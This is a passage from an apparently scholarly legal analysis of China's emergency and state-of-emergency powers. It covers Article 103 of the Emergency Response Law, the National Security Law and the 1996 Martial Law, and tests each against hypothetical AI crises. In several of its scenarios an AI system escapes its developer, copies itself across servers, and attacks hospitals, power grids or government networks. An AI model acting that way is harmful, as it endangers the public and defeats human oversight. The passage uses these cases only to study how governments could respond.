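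Whether the power covers an AI-driven cyberattack depends on how the clause is read. On a strict reading, the restriction must serve the handling of a social security incident, so an attack that officials treat as an accident would not qualify. On a looser reading, protecting national security is enough by itself. The strict reading seems better, because the clause names a particular kind of incident and national security would otherwise cover almost anything. In a real crisis, however, the State Council would decide which reading to use, and it would probably choose the one that let it act.

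A regional restriction could isolate a cluster of data centres in one city, but cloud companies spread their work across many places. If an AI system had copied itself to servers in five provinces, a restriction in one would leave the copies in the other four connected. The State Council could presumably approve restrictions in all five, but these would also cut off hospitals, banks and the engineers trying to fix the problem.

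### Suspending an online service

Officials have several ways to stop a single service, and in most AI incidents they would probably try these before restricting a whole region. The emergency power is in Article 73, which lets the government leading the response halt a business activity that might spread the harm. The government does not have to prove that the provider broke a rule or get approval from the State Council.

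The Cybersecurity Law offers a more technical option. After a cybersecurity incident, the authorities investigate and require the network operator to take technical and other necessary measures to remove the danger and stop the harm from growing. This provision was Article 55 in the 2016 law and, by the same count, is now Article 57. It does not mention suspension, but taking a compromised model offline is an obvious necessary measure.

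China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI also let regulators suspend a service as a penalty when the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company is still testing internally. This is a significant gap if the most dangerous systems are unreleased.

Article 96 of the Emergency Response Law applies to companies more generally. If a company's failure to take required precautions leads to a relatively major or worse incident, local authorities must order it to suspend business and must suspend or revoke its licences. They also impose a fine of up to 200,000 yuan, or up to one million yuan (about $150,000) in especially serious cases. The fine would be trivial for a large AI company, so the suspension would be a more serious penalty.

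Penalties require a violation, which can take time to establish, so Article 73 is the better tool during an incident. A provider suspended in any of these ways has no express right to compensation for lost revenue.

### Ending the response

Article 86 requires the government in charge to announce the end of the response and stop the emergency measures once the threat is under control or gone. One or more members of the NPC Standing Committee proposed the duty to announce during the review of 25 June 2024, three days before the legislature passed the law.

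The article also requires officials to take or continue whatever measures are necessary to prevent secondary incidents or a recurrence, so it does not guarantee a quick return to normal. After an AI incident, officials could use this provision to keep a model offline while investigators looked for hidden copies. The law also sets no fixed limit on how long a response can last. The 2023 draft would have required governments to state the duration when they activated a response, but the final Article 72 requires only the *expected* duration.

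Article 25 provides some oversight afterwards by requiring the government to give a special report on its emergency work to the standing committee of the people's congress at its own level. The report would come too late to help a company that had spent months under a suspension order.

### What these powers do not clearly allow

The ordinary powers do not clearly cover several things the authorities might want to do in an AI crisis. Even if a power is missing, that alone does not satisfy the Article 103 test.

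The power to requisition property does not clearly allow officials to seize or destroy a model's weights, the numerical values that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Requisition suits property that officials can use and then return, which they cannot do with a file they have deleted. Article 83 might support a demand for a copy of the weights, if they count as information the response needs, but its necessity limit and the duty of confidentiality suggest a narrower use. Officials could more easily order a company to stop running a model than to erase it.

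The government probably also could not halt AI development across the country as a precaution. Article 73 is aimed at activities that might make a particular incident worse. If one company's model had escaped, officials could probably stop other companies from running the same model. Stopping every company from training any advanced model would be hard to reconcile with Article 10, unless there were evidence that the others posed a similar danger. The State Council could instead adopt new regulations, but that is a different kind of power and would normally be slower.

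A nationwide internet shutdown has a similar problem. The Cybersecurity Law refers to a specified region, and that phrase would be meaningless if it could cover the whole country. Even a regional shutdown has an uncertain legal basis if the incident remains a cybersecurity accident with no wider disorder.

The powers also have territorial limits. The Cybersecurity Law applies to networks within mainland China, which in Chinese legal usage excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. If a model were running on rented servers in Singapore, officials could try to block its traffic and could order a Chinese developer to use whatever access it still had, but they could not requisition the servers or order the foreign operator to switch them off. Declaring a state of emergency would not change this, because the declaration would have no legal force in Singapore.

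## The test for a state of emergency and who decides

A state of emergency requires both an especially major incident that ordinary measures cannot control and a formal decision by one of two bodies. The NPC Standing Committee decides for the whole country or an entire province, and the State Council decides for part of a province. Article 103 of the Emergency Response Law contains the test but no procedure. China planned a separate statute on states of emergency but dropped it, so the procedure has to come from the Constitution and from each body's ordinary meeting rules.

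### The four conditions of Article 103

Article 103 is in the law's final chapter, next to housekeeping provisions such as the date of entry into force. The Chinese text, on the website of China's disease control centre, contains four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. An especially major incident has occurred.
2. It poses a major threat to people's lives and property, national security, public security, the ecological environment or social order.
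3. The emergency measures in this law and in other relevant laws, regulations and rules cannot eliminate, effectively control or mitigate the serious social harm.
4. It is necessary to enter a state of emergency.

The incident must have occurred, so a forecast or a red alert is not enough. A model that had escaped its developer might already count as an incident, but it would be harder to call that incident "especially major" before the model had done serious harm. The State Council or its designated department writes the grading standards, so when the State Council is the deciding body, it controls part of the test it must meet.

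The requirement of a threatened interest is easier to meet. One interest is enough, and the incident only has to threaten it. The economy is not on the list, although Article 75 gives the central authorities special powers over economic disruption. If AI agents brought down the payment system, officials would have to describe the result as a threat to property, social order or national security. They could do so fairly easily, because Article 2 of the National Security Law defines national security to include the sustained development of the economy and society. That definition is so broad that almost any incident in the top grade would qualify.

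The hardest condition to meet is that ordinary measures are inadequate. The Chinese sentence puts a single "cannot" (不能) before "eliminate", "effectively control" and "mitigate", and the natural reading is that ordinary measures must be unable to do any of the three. Suppose AI-driven attacks disabled forty hospitals on Monday. Officials then disconnected some networks and shut down servers, and on Thursday the attacks disabled only five. The harm would still be serious, but officials would be mitigating it by ordinary means, so the incident would probably not meet the condition.

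Article 17, on when a county must report upwards, repeats "cannot" before "effectively control" and does not mention mitigation. A county that had contained a fire but could not put it out would arguably have to ask for help. The drafters may not have intended this difference from the test for a state of emergency, but it makes sense because calling in a higher government is routine, unlike declaring a state of emergency.

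The necessity condition can matter even when ordinary measures have failed, because extraordinary measures might fail too. If nobody knew how to stop a program that was copying itself from server to server, a state of emergency would be necessary only if it helped in some other way, such as by letting the government deal with the resulting shortages. The law does not define necessity, so this reading is an inference from the fact that the drafters listed it separately from the failure of ordinary measures.

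### The 2007 version

The test predates the revised law. Article 69 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2007) had the same four conditions, the same two deciding bodies and the same reference to the Constitution for powers and procedure. The most visible difference is that the 2024 text refers to the "ecological environment" where the 2007 law referred to the environment.

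Wei's comparison of the drafts shows that the state of emergency clause had the same wording in December 2021, in December 2023 and in the final text. Only its number changed, from Article 99 to 102 and then to 103. Over the same period, legislators rewrote the provisions on requisition and on demands for information. COVID-19 therefore led them to adjust the ordinary powers but not the threshold for a state of emergency.

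They may have left the clause alone because they were satisfied with it, or because they thought any real change belonged in a different statute. Either way, older legal writing about Article 69 is still useful for understanding Article 103.

### Whether officials must try ordinary measures first

Article 103 does not make clear whether officials must first try ordinary measures and fail, or need only judge that those measures would be inadequate. The difference hardly matters in a slow disaster, because officials will have tried most measures by the time anyone proposes a state of emergency, but it could matter a great deal in an AI incident that unfolds over a few hours.

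The text can reasonably be read as requiring officials to try the law's measures before a state of emergency. The condition begins with the verb "take" or "adopt" (采取), and the English version of the 2007 law refers to harm that officials cannot control "by taking the measures" in the law. Article 10 also supports this reading. It requires officials to choose the measure that does least damage to people's rights, and they have little basis for saying that a mild measure will fail if they have never used it.

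However, "cannot" describes an inability rather than a past failure. The ordinary Chinese for "failed to" is 未能, which the drafters did not use here. They did use the same negative (未) repeatedly in Articles 95 and 96, which punish officials and companies for precautions they did not take. The rest of the law is also forward-looking, because an incident only has to be capable of causing serious harm.

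Practical considerations also support letting officials declare a state of emergency before ordinary measures have failed. Suppose an AI system was attacking the controls of a regional power grid, and engineers estimated that the grid would fail in two hours and that isolating the affected networks would take six. Officials would already know that this ordinary measure was too slow, so making them wait for the blackout would serve no purpose.

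A reasonable judgement is therefore probably enough, but it has to be about particular measures. The deciding body should be able to name the ordinary powers available and explain why each would be insufficient. Saying that the crisis was unprecedented, or that extraordinary measures would be more convenient, would not satisfy Article 103.

The weakness of this condition is that Article 103 does not require the deciding body to explain its reasoning, publish findings, consult experts or list the measures officials have tried. Article 57 does require governments to set up a system for consulting experts on emergencies, and a careful State Council would presumably use it. But an outside observer might have only the declaration to judge by.

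### Whether a social security incident can be "especially major"

The other difficulty is that Article 103 requires an especially major incident, while Article 3 leaves social security incidents ungraded. If "especially major" in Article 103 refers strictly to the scale in Article 3, no social security incident could lead to a state of emergency under this law, however many people it killed.

One argument for this reading is that martial law already exists for turmoil and riots, so the drafters might have wanted Article 103 for everything else. But terrorism and financial panics are also social security incidents, and many of them would involve no riot. Under this reading, a coordinated terrorist attack on several cities' water supplies would fit neither martial law nor Article 103.

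The wording of the law also counts against the strict reading. Article 103 lists national security and social order among the interests it protects, and social security incidents are the kind most likely to threaten them. Article 19 puts the State Council in charge of especially major incidents and excludes none of the four kinds. Article 3 allows other laws, administrative regulations and the State Council to depart from its scale, and the national plan leaves the grading of social security incidents to separate rules. A social security incident could therefore be especially major under those rules.

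A social security incident can probably qualify, but the legal basis is less clear than for an earthquake or an epidemic. So if officials reclassified a serious AI incident as a social security incident to gain control of the electricity supply under Article 74, the common grading scale would no longer apply, and it would be slightly harder to show that Article 103 did.

Readers of the English version of the 2007 law may think the problem is larger than it is, because Article 3 in that version also omits natural disasters from the graded list. This is almost certainly a translation error.

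### The National Security Law's looser trigger

A second statute provides for a state of emergency. Article 64 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) applies when an especially major event endangers national security. It covers war and mobilization in the same sentence, and its conditions are looser than those in Article 103.

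| | Emergency Response Law, Article 103 | National Security Law, Article 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An especially major emergency incident | An especially major event that endangers national security |
| Are ordinary measures inadequate? | They must be | No such condition |
| Is the step necessary? | It must be | It must be |
| What can follow | A state of emergency | A state of emergency, a state of war, or general or partial mobilization |
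| Who decides | NPC Standing Committee or State Council | NPC, its Standing Committee or the State Council |

Article 64 uses the general word for an event (事件) rather than the term for an emergency incident (突发事件), so the event does not have to be sudden. The article could therefore cover an AI system that had been quietly interfering with government networks for a year. The National Security Law also has no grading scale, so "especially major" ("especially grave" in some English translations) presumably has its everyday meaning.

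Article 64 gives some support to the idea that the government could avoid the hardest part of Article 103 by calling a crisis a national security matter. It requires the deciding bodies to follow the "powers and procedures" in the Constitution and relevant laws, but does not mention conditions in those laws.

But Article 64 mainly identifies the bodies that can decide, and its general wording is unlikely to make the detailed test in another law irrelevant. For an event that is also an emergency incident, the safer reading is that both articles apply. Relying on Article 64 alone is more plausible for a threat that is not an emergency incident.

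Article 66 of the National Security Law also requires measures in a national security crisis to be proportionate to the nature, degree and extent of the possible harm, and requires officials to choose the option that best protects people's rights. These requirements would apply to the measures even if the declaration relied only on Article 64.

### The role of the Party's national security body

Article 62 of the National Security Law calls for a unified and coordinated system of crisis control. Under Article 63, when a "major" event endangers national security, central departments and the localities concerned activate their emergency plans and take control measures. They do so under the unified arrangements of the "central national security leading body", which in practice is the Party's Central National Security Commission. Article 56 also requires government departments to send the Commission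 regular assessments of national security risks.

Article 64 does not mention the leading body. The law therefore gives the Party's commission an express role in directing the response to a major event, but leaves the formal decision on a state of emergency to state organs. If an AI-driven attack hit several ministries, the commission could coordinate the cyberspace office, the police and the provinces from the start, but it could not declare a state of emergency on its own.

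The state organs do not make this decision independently of the Party. Article 3 of the National People's Congress' *Organic Law of the State Council of the People's Republic of China* (2024) requires the State Council to uphold the authority of the Party's Central Committee and implement its decisions. The official gazette on NPC Observer shows that the Standing Committee added a similar clause to its own rules of procedure in June 2022, requiring it to uphold the Party's leadership and to hold its meetings according to its statutory powers and procedures.

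These clauses are further evidence that the Party leadership would decide first. They also suggest that the public would see an announcement that the Politburo had met and called for "extraordinary measures". That would be a strong sign that a declaration was coming, but the ordinary regime would still apply until the Standing Committee or the State Council acted.

### How the Constitution divides the decision

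Who decides depends on the area that the state of emergency would cover. Article 67 of the Constitution gives the Standing Committee its power to decide, Article 89 gives the State Council its power, and Article 80 requires the President to proclaim the state of emergency. Articles 35 to 37 of the National Security Law repeat the arrangement.

Who decides depends on the area the state of emergency covers, not on how severe the crisis is. A state of emergency across all of Shanghai would need a decision by the Standing Committee, because Shanghai ranks as a province. One across all of Shenzhen, which has well over ten million people, would need only a decision by the State Council, because Shenzhen is a city within Guangdong province. The State Council could decide on an industrial disaster that killed thousands of people in one city, while the Standing Committee would decide on a less deadly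 crisis across a small province.

The Constitution does not specify how large a "part" can be. In theory, the State Council could decide on a state of emergency in every county of a province except one, or in parts of twenty provinces at once. Either would follow the wording but defeat the purpose of reserving province-wide decisions for the legislature. The Standing Committee would have good reason to object, although it has rarely confronted the State Council in public.

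A geographic rule fits AI incidents badly because a developer might be in Hangzhou, its servers in Guizhou and most of the victims in Beijing. If the government needed extraordinary powers only over the servers, the State Council could declare a state of emergency in the counties where they were located. If the harmful system was spreading through networks across the country, a declaration for a few counties would be of little use, and only the Standing Committee could declare one for the whole country.

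Article 103 does not specify who proposes a declaration. The State Council would most likely request one, since it handles especially major incidents and the premier signs its proposals to the Standing Committee under Article 9 of the Organic Law. The 1996 Martial Law expressly provides for this route when martial law covers an entire province, but no law requires such a request for a state of emergency.

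The President's role is formal. Under Article 80, he proclaims a state of emergency on the decision of the NPC or its Standing Committee, and he has no power to start one himself. When the State Council decides on a state of emergency in part of a province, the Constitution does not require a presidential proclamation. The premier would probably issue the order, as the Martial Law provides when martial law is imposed on part of a province. Premier Li Peng signed the order that imposed martial law on parts of Beijing in May 1989.

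### What changed in 2004

The National People's Congress' *2004 Amendment to the Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2004), adopted on 14 March, replaced "martial law" (戒严) with "state of emergency" in all three articles that used the term, but kept the division of authority between the Standing Committee and the State Council.

The main effect of the 2004 amendment was to widen the emergency power. Martial law is a response to disorder, so it would have been an odd label for the response to a flood or an epidemic. Wang Zhaoguo, who presented the amendment to the NPC, explained that a state of emergency includes martial law but is not limited to it. An AI accident with no rioting or violence could therefore lead to a constitutional state of emergency today. Before 2004, the government would have had to impose martial law or rely on ordinary powers.

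The amendment also changed the wording of the President's role in Article 80, though the English translation hides this by using "proclaims" in both versions. The old text had the President issue "martial law orders" (发布戒严令), while the new one has him "proclaim entry" into a state of emergency (宣布进入紧急状态). A declaration today would therefore probably take the form of a proclamation, perhaps accompanied by separate orders on particular measures.

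The more important change was to the State Council's power. The amendment added the words "in accordance with the provisions of law" to Article 89, which sets out the State Council's powers, but not to Article 67, which sets out the Standing Committee's. The State Council therefore has a constitutional duty to satisfy the legal conditions for a state of emergency, including those in Article 103. Article 103 also applies to the Standing Committee, which ought to follow the statutes but has the power to amend them.

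This difference is easy to miss in English because the translation of Article 37 of the National Security Law omits the phrase "in accordance with law" (依照法律规定), which is in the Chinese text. The Chinese version also appears under a second English title, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *State Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015). Readers may confuse this law with a 1993 statute of the same name, which the Standing Committee repealed in 2014.

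It seems too strict to read the phrase in Article 89 as requiring a dedicated law on states of emergency before the State Council can use its power. The Emergency Response Law already contains conditions, and that reading would mean a constitutional power has been unusable for more than twenty years. Still, the State Council has little law to follow.

Citations to these provisions can also be confusing. Another translation, the National People's Congress' *2004 Amendments to the PRC Constitution* (2004), numbers the relevant changes as Articles 26, 27 and 29, which are the articles of the amendment that alter Articles 67, 80 and 89 of the Constitution. The Standing Committee's power was item 20 of Article 67 in 2004 but is item 21 today, because a 2018 amendment added an item to the list.

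### How quickly each body could act

The State Council could decide within hours. Under Article 7 of its Organic Law, it must settle significant matters at a plenary or executive meeting, and the premier convenes both. An executive meeting includes only the premier, the vice-premiers, the state councillors and the secretary-general, about ten people in recent years. The law sets no notice period. The premier then signs the decision, and Article 8 requires the State Council to publish it promptly unless the law requires secrecy.

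That exception for secrecy would make little sense for a state of emergency. People cannot obey restrictions they have not heard of, and Article 67 of the National Security Law requires the authorities to inform the public about a national security crisis and how they are handling it. The government could plausibly keep some details secret, such as the technical weakness an AI system was exploiting, but not the declaration itself.

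The Standing Committee is larger, with roughly 170 members, and more than half must take part. Its *Rules of Procedure of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress* (2022) provide for a session about every two months, normally with seven days' notice, but also allow a special session at short notice. Since the 2022 revision, members can attend online, and China Justice Observer's *Rules of Procedure of the Standing Committee of National People's Congress (2022)* (2022) explains that those who do so vote by a show of hands or other means.

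The Standing Committee can meet and make a decision the day after a session is announced. On 24 July 2023, its leaders announced that it would meet the next day, and on 25 July it removed Qin Gang as foreign minister and appointed Wang Yi in his place. The subject was very different from a state of emergency, and the leadership had probably settled the outcome beforehand. But it would probably do the same before a declaration, so the example is a fair guide to how long the formal steps take.

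The presidential proclamation need not add delay. For example, when the Standing Committee amended its rules of procedure on 24 June 2022, Xi Jinping signed the order promulgating the amendment on the same day.

A reasonable estimate is therefore a few hours for the State Council and about a day for the Standing Committee. An online session might be faster, but during an AI-driven attack on communications, officials might not trust an online vote and members outside Beijing could have trouble travelling. These estimates leave out the time the leadership would need to understand the incident and agree on a response, which could easily be longer than the meetings.

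The State Council and the Standing Committee could act in sequence. If an AI system were disrupting hospitals in several provinces, the State Council could declare a state of emergency in the worst-affected cities, and the Standing Committee could extend it to whole provinces the next day. No provision requires the Standing Committee to confirm the State Council's decision, so the local declaration would remain valid even if the Standing Committee never met. Meanwhile, all the ordinary powers would still be available.

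### Hong Kong and Macau

Hong Kong and Macau have a separate rule in Article 18 of their Basic Laws, the statutes that serve as their constitutions. The NPC Standing Committee can decide that either region is in a state of emergency if turmoil there endangers national unity or security and the region's government cannot control it. The central government can then order relevant national laws to apply in the region.

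This trigger is narrower than the one in Article 103 because it requires turmoil. An AI accident that shut down Hong Kong's airport and hospitals would not be enough unless it also led to serious disorder. The State Council also has no power of its own to decide on a state of emergency in part of either region.

The National Security Law does not fill the gap. Its Article 40 makes Hong Kong and Macau responsible for safeguarding national security, but officials said in 2015 that the law would not be put into force there, according to C3S, an Indian research centre on China. Hong Kong's government can also make emergency regulations under a colonial-era ordinance, as it did in October 2019 to ban face masks at protests, but doing so does not create a state of emergency under the Basic Law.

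### How to recognise an invalid declaration

Formal defects are the easiest to find. A reader can check whether the right body made the decision for the area covered, and then look for the matching documents.

| Area | Who must decide | Documents to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The whole country, or one or more entire provinces | NPC Standing Committee | A decision of the Standing Committee and a presidential proclamation based on it |
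| Part of a province | State Council | A decision or order of the State Council, signed by the premier |
| Hong Kong or Macau | NPC Standing Committee | A decision under Article 18 of the Basic Law |

A provincial government, ministry or Party committee cannot validly declare a state of emergency, however serious the crisis. Some local governments announced "wartime" controls during COVID-19, but they had no power to put their areas into a constitutional state of emergency. A valid declaration should also use the constitutional term (紧急状态), not the term for an emergency response (应急响应).

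If the State Council created a national emergency command for an AI crisis, the command would almost certainly not inherit the State Council's power to declare a state of emergency. Under Article 20 of the Emergency Response Law, a command's orders have the same effect as those of the government that set it up, but that article covers decisions about responding to an incident. Article 103, on states of emergency, names the State Council itself, and the Organic Law requires a plenary or executive meeting for significant matters.

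A declaration can also be invalid because the body that made it lacks the power to declare a state of emergency for that area. The State Council could declare one in Chengdu, but not in the whole of Sichuan province. The President could not proclaim one without a decision from the NPC or its Standing Committee. The Constitution does not specify whether a Standing Committee decision takes effect before the President proclaims the state of emergency, so the sensible course would be to treat the declaration as incomplete until then.

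Substantive defects are much harder to prove. For example, the State Council might declare a state of emergency over an AI-driven data leak that a single company could have stopped by switching off a server. The declaration would have the correct form but fail the test in Article 103, because an ordinary order would have been enough. An outsider could argue this from public facts, but officials could reply that they had secret information about the threat. The lack of a published explanation would be a reason for suspicion but would not by itself invalidate the declaration.

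The legislature would be responsible for correcting an invalid declaration. Under the Constitution, the Standing Committee can annul a State Council decision that violates the Constitution or the law, and the full NPC can change or annul an inappropriate decision of its Standing Committee. The NPC is politically unlikely to use this power, and would be slow to do so because it normally meets only once a year.

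The Supreme People's Court's 2018 interpretation of the Administrative Litigation Law treats the declaration of a state of emergency by an authorised state organ as an act of state, which people cannot challenge in an administrative lawsuit. This protection applies only if the organ is authorised. If a county declared its own state of emergency and closed a data centre, the operator could sue over the closure and argue that the county had no authority to make the declaration. The county would probably defend the closure as an ordinary measure under Article 73, and the court could uphold it on that basis even though the declaration had no legal effect.

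## What powers a declared state of emergency gives

Declaring a state of emergency gives Chinese officials few clearly defined new powers. The Constitution allows the declaration and Article 103 of the Emergency Response Law sets the test for making it, but China appears to have no general statute on what officials may do after a declaration. The government began drafting such a statute after the SARS epidemic of 2003, then narrowed it into the Emergency Response Law. The most detailed statute on exceptional powers is still the Martial Law of 1996, which applies only to turmoil, riots and similar disorder.

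### The abandoned state of emergency bill

State Council departments set up a drafting group in May 2003, during the SARS epidemic, according to a publicity outline on Hainan University's website. The group studied the emergency laws of more than ten countries, including the United States, Russia, Germany and Japan. China Daily's *Blueprint to cope with crises* (2004) noted that Chinese law did not explicitly define a state of emergency at the time.

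The State Council's legislative affairs office assigned the drafting to a group of Tsinghua University professors, whose leading members included Yu An, a specialist in administrative law. Meng (2004) reported in *State of emergency law to set basic rights* that the group had finished a draft by April 2004 and that the NPC Standing Committee planned a first review that December.

The planned bill would have filled much of the present gap. It was to define a state of emergency and include clauses on releasing information, limiting transport and communications, and operating the justice system during the emergency. Yu said it would set an upper limit on state power and a minimum level of citizens' rights. He had SARS in mind, because he thought some localities had relied too heavily on quarantine during the outbreak and come close to violating people's rights.

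The bill was also meant to organize existing law. China Daily's *Amendment paves way for emergency bill* (2004) explains that emergency powers were scattered across statutes on floods, earthquakes and infectious disease. Yu wanted a general law on the problems common to all emergencies.

In March 2004 the NPC added "state of emergency" to the Constitution in a package of amendments that passed easily, by 2,863 votes to 10 with 17 abstentions (Holbig 2004, *Auf dem Weg zur konstitutionellen Einparteienherrschaft?*). But the Standing Committee did not take up the bill until June 2006, by which time it had a new name and a narrower subject.

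Yu said the law was renamed because it would focus on "local emergencies" rather than on extreme situations that called for the "extreme limitation and deprivation of citizen rights", according to *NPCSC To Examine a Draft Emergency Response Law in June* (2006) by the CECC, a US government commission on China. This was a practical choice because China had about 5.6 million emergency incidents in 2004, with 210,000 deaths, and a law on states of emergency would have helped with almost none of them.

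Chinese accounts of the law often add that a state of emergency would rarely be necessary, and that the Constitution and the Martial Law would be enough if it were. This reasonably explains how one could be declared, but it poorly explains what officials could do during a flood or an epidemic, because the Martial Law covers neither.

The drafting also left some work on rights unfinished. In February 2006, Wang Yongqing, a senior official in the State Council's legislative office, wrote in the People's Daily that emergency restrictions needed basic limits. He listed protection against unlawful killing, the right to a fair trial, equality before the law and freedom of religious belief. He also wanted compensation for seized property and a way to seek redress. The Emergency Response Law has rules on compensation for requisition, but it does not list the rights that officials must respect even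 in a state of emergency.

The Standing Committee adopted the narrower law on 30 August 2007. An unsigned question-and-answer text on Jilin University's website explains the law's aims in detail without mentioning a state of emergency. Only a single article at the end, now Article 103, still dealt with the original subject.

### The two sources of extraordinary measures

Under Article 103, officials can take the measures that other laws provide for during a state of emergency, or the NPC Standing Committee can make separate rules (另行规定). The article lists no extraordinary measures of its own.

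China had 35 laws, 37 administrative regulations and 55 departmental rules on emergencies by the time of the 2007 law, according to the Jilin text. Officials can use most of the powers in this first source without a declaration, including those for floods and epidemics. These powers count as ordinary measures under Article 103, so a state of emergency presupposes that they are inadequate.

Few existing provisions refer to a state of emergency. One is Article 54 of the Patent Law, under which the patent authority can let a company use a patented invention without the owner's consent. In an AI crisis, this could let another company use a patented security technique, although the patent authority could not make the owner hand over its code. Even this power does not depend on a declaration, because the article also covers other extraordinary situations and the public interest.

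The second source is potentially very broad. The Standing Committee can write rules for the specific crisis, and these could cover measures that the ordinary powers do not clearly allow. For example, it could require every data centre in the affected area to delete copies of a particular model, or order all developers there to stop training models of the same type.

The Constitution would still apply. It has no clause that suspends citizens' rights during a state of emergency, and under Article 37 the police can arrest someone only with the approval of a procuratorate (the state prosecution service) or by decision of a court. But Chinese courts do not strike down statutes for violating the Constitution, so it would mostly be up to the Standing Committee to check whether its own decisions comply.

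The State Council has less power. It can declare a state of emergency in part of a province, but Article 103 does not let it write its own extraordinary measures. The Legislation Law, which governs how China makes laws, also reserves some subjects for statutes, including the requisition of private property and compulsory measures that restrict personal freedom. The Standing Committee cannot delegate lawmaking on such compulsory measures to the State Council.

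If the State Council declared a state of emergency in Hangzhou at midnight because an AI system was attacking the city's hospitals, it could send in officials, coordinate ministries and use every power already in law. To confine a company's engineers to their office until they had fixed the problem, it would probably have to wait about a day for the Standing Committee to meet. In practice the State Council might not wait, but the legal basis for acting without the Standing Committee would be weak.

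A declaration alone would therefore have little legal effect, because officials would mostly have the same powers as before. An observer can look for a second document, a Standing Committee decision that lists the extraordinary measures and who can use them.

### What the National Security Law adds

Articles 65 to 68 of the National Security Law are the nearest thing China has to general rules on exceptional powers. Article 65 applies once the state has decided to enter a state of emergency or war, or to carry out national defence mobilization. The authorities in charge of controlling a national security crisis can then take special measures (特别措施) that restrict the rights of people and organisations or give them additional duties.

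Under Article 65, declaring a state of emergency can lead to serious restrictions on rights and to additional duties. The authorities can impose these only under existing laws or rules of the Standing Committee, the same two sources as in Article 103. For example, disconnecting a cloud company from the internet would restrict its rights, and making its engineers work through the night to trace an AI agent would give them an additional duty.

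The proportionality rule in Article 66 applies to these measures too, so officials must still choose the less harmful of two effective measures after a declaration. Even if the Standing Committee let them disconnect any network in a province, they would have to leave hospitals online if isolating one data centre would stop an attack.

Article 67 requires the authorities to report a crisis promptly and to inform the public. Article 68 requires them to lift the control measures promptly once the threat is under control or gone, and to deal with the aftermath.

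Under Article 68, controlling the threat is enough to trigger the duty. This matters for an AI incident because officials may never be able to prove that no copy of a harmful program survives on a forgotten server. But officials decide for themselves when the threat is under control. None of the four articles sets a maximum duration, requires the Standing Committee to vote on an extension or gives anyone outside the government a way to demand an end.

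The articles also omit the matters Wang raised in 2006. They contain no list of protected rights, no rules on compensation and no special procedure for complaints. A company that lost its servers under Article 65 would have to rely on any compensation provisions in the underlying law or Standing Committee decision.

### The Martial Law of 1996

The NPC Standing Committee's *Martial Law of the People's Republic of China* (1996) is far more specific. It allows martial law only when turmoil, a riot or a serious disturbance gravely endangers national unity, national security or public safety, and the authorities cannot keep order and protect lives and property without extraordinary measures. Unlike Article 103, the law does not refer to graded incidents, so officials do not have to show that a riot is "especially major".

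The NPC Standing Committee's *Martial Law of the People's Republic of China (Chinese Text)* (1996), which the same US commission reproduces, calls this situation a 紧急状态, the term for "state of emergency" that entered the Constitution eight years later. In the 1996 law, the term describes actual circumstances, to which the state responds with martial law, whereas in the Constitution today it refers to a legal condition that exists only after a formal decision.

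Who decides on martial law and who organises it both depend on the area covered. The State Council organises it for the whole country or an entire province. The provincial government organises it for part of a province, although the State Council can take over. The order must state the area, the starting time and the organising body, but need not include an end date.

The organising body sets up a command to coordinate the work. The police and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, carry it out. If they need help, the State Council can ask the Central Military Commission to send the army. Soldiers work within the command's overall plan but take their orders from a military body that the commission chooses.

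The armed police are also less of a civilian force than in 1996, when they answered partly to the State Council. The 2020 law on the force, which NPC Observer reproduces, puts them under the centralised leadership of the Party's central authorities and the Central Military Commission. So the State Council would presumably need the commission's cooperation for any large operation, even one that used no soldiers.

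The table below compares the main martial law powers with those available in ordinary response. The last column is an inference, since the law predates modern AI.

| Martial law power | Nearest ordinary power | Possible use in an AI crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Control of post, telecommunications and other communications (Article 13) | Temporary network restrictions in a region, with State Council approval | Cutting the connections that an AI system uses to attack or spread |
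| Press controls (Article 13) | None as broad in the Emergency Response Law | Limiting AI-generated false reports, along with some accurate ones |
| Bans on gatherings and strikes (Article 13) | Restrictions on activities in public places | Very little, unless the crisis causes unrest |
| Traffic controls and curfews (Articles 14 and 15) | Traffic control and restrictions on movement | Keeping people away from data centres and power stations |
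| Special controls on weapons, explosives and dangerous chemicals (Article 16) | Control of sources of danger | Limiting supplies if AI had helped someone to plan a chemical attack |
| Requisition by commanders on the spot (Article 17) | Requisition by governments and their departments | Taking over a data centre whose owner refused to cooperate |
| Detention outside the normal time limits (Articles 24 and 27) | Ordinary police powers | Holding people suspected of directing the attack |

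Martial law makes requisition faster. In a very urgent situation, a police or army commander can take a building or vehicle immediately, as long as the owner gets a receipt. The government must return the property and pay for damage. Unlike the Emergency Response Law, martial law doesn't expressly require the government to pay for using the property.

The detention powers are the largest departure from normal law. Officers can hold people who break a curfew until it ends in the morning. They can also immediately detain anyone who obstructs them, defies traffic controls, or is committing or strongly suspected of committing a crime against state security or public order. They must register and question detainees promptly, and release anyone they don't need to hold.

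During martial law, the Criminal Procedure Law's time limits on detention need not apply, and the Martial Law sets no limit of its own. A procuratorate must still approve a formal arrest, but someone could be detained for weeks before that. In 1997, Amnesty International criticised the Martial Law for adding to China's "existing legal tools of repression".

Officers can use guns when lesser force cannot stop certain kinds of violence, such as an attack on someone's life or on a guarded site. Guarded sites include government headquarters, broadcasters, airports and essential utilities. A power company's control room would probably qualify, but the rules on force apply to violent people and do not help against an intrusion into its computers.

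Martial law ends by the same procedure that started it, so the State Council must itself lift any order it made. The organising body can drop individual measures earlier, for instance by ending a curfew while keeping controls on telecommunications.

Article 31 allows a smaller response that can put police cordons and soldiers on the streets without martial law. If a serious riot breaks out in part of one county or city and no martial law decision has been made yet, the provincial government can, with the State Council's approval, control traffic, search and disperse rioters, and detain the organisers. The Central Military Commission can also send troops to help.

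### The martial law orders of 1989

China imposed martial law twice in 1989, first in Lhasa and then in parts of Beijing. Both orders relied on the State Council's power under Article 89 of the Constitution, because China had not yet enacted its Martial Law statute.

| | Lhasa | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Riots that the government blamed on separatists | Serious "turmoil" during the student-led protests |
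| Start | Midnight at the start of 8 March 1989 | 10 a.m. on 20 May 1989 |
| Deciding body | State Council | State Council |
| Area | Lhasa, within the Tibet Autonomous Region | Eight districts of Beijing |
| Organising body | Government of the Tibet Autonomous Region | Beijing municipal government |
| End | 1 May 1990 | 11 January 1990 |

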